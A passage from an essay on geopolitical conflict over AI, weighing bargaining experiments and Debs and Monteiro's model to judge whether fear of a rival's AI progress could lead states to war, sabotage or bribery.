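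Experiments can create shifts of that size. Tingley's players faced a 40-point rise in their rival's chance of winning, and Abbink's a 50-point rise. But the experimenters told players the odds, whereas governments would have to guess about both the rival's AI and its military value. The stakes were also tiny. Abbink and colleagues point out that losing a few yuan is not like losing hundreds of millions of lives. Real leaders might be much more cautious than students, or more ruthless if they thought their country's survival was at risk. Still, Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from the players.

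The directions of these effects are therefore better guides to AI than the percentages. We can reasonably expect conflict to be more likely when the anticipated shift in power is larger, and less likely when both sides recognise the harm it would cause. The percentages do not justify concluding that about half of all declining powers would attack, or that a conversation between two presidents would halve the risk.

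Debs and Monteiro's model seems to fit an AI race better than models in which power shifts on a fixed schedule, because AI capabilities depend on investments that governments and firms choose and can partly hide. If so, the most relevant historical lesson for AI may be that suspicion alone can start a war. But when the model predicts peace, it assumes that a state can stop a visible programme by threatening to attack it, and critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doubt that such a threat would work against hundreds of AI facilities. If they are right, more openness could just show the weaker side how quickly it was falling behind.

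Conflict over AI may also take forms other than war. A state that feared a rival's AI might sabotage the rival's training runs or bribe its researchers, and those years would look peaceful in a study that counts only wars. Researchers who want evidence about AI before a war happens could study these lesser conflicts. They would need to record at the time what each government believed about its rival's AI, because later estimates would be biased by knowing who pulled ahead.
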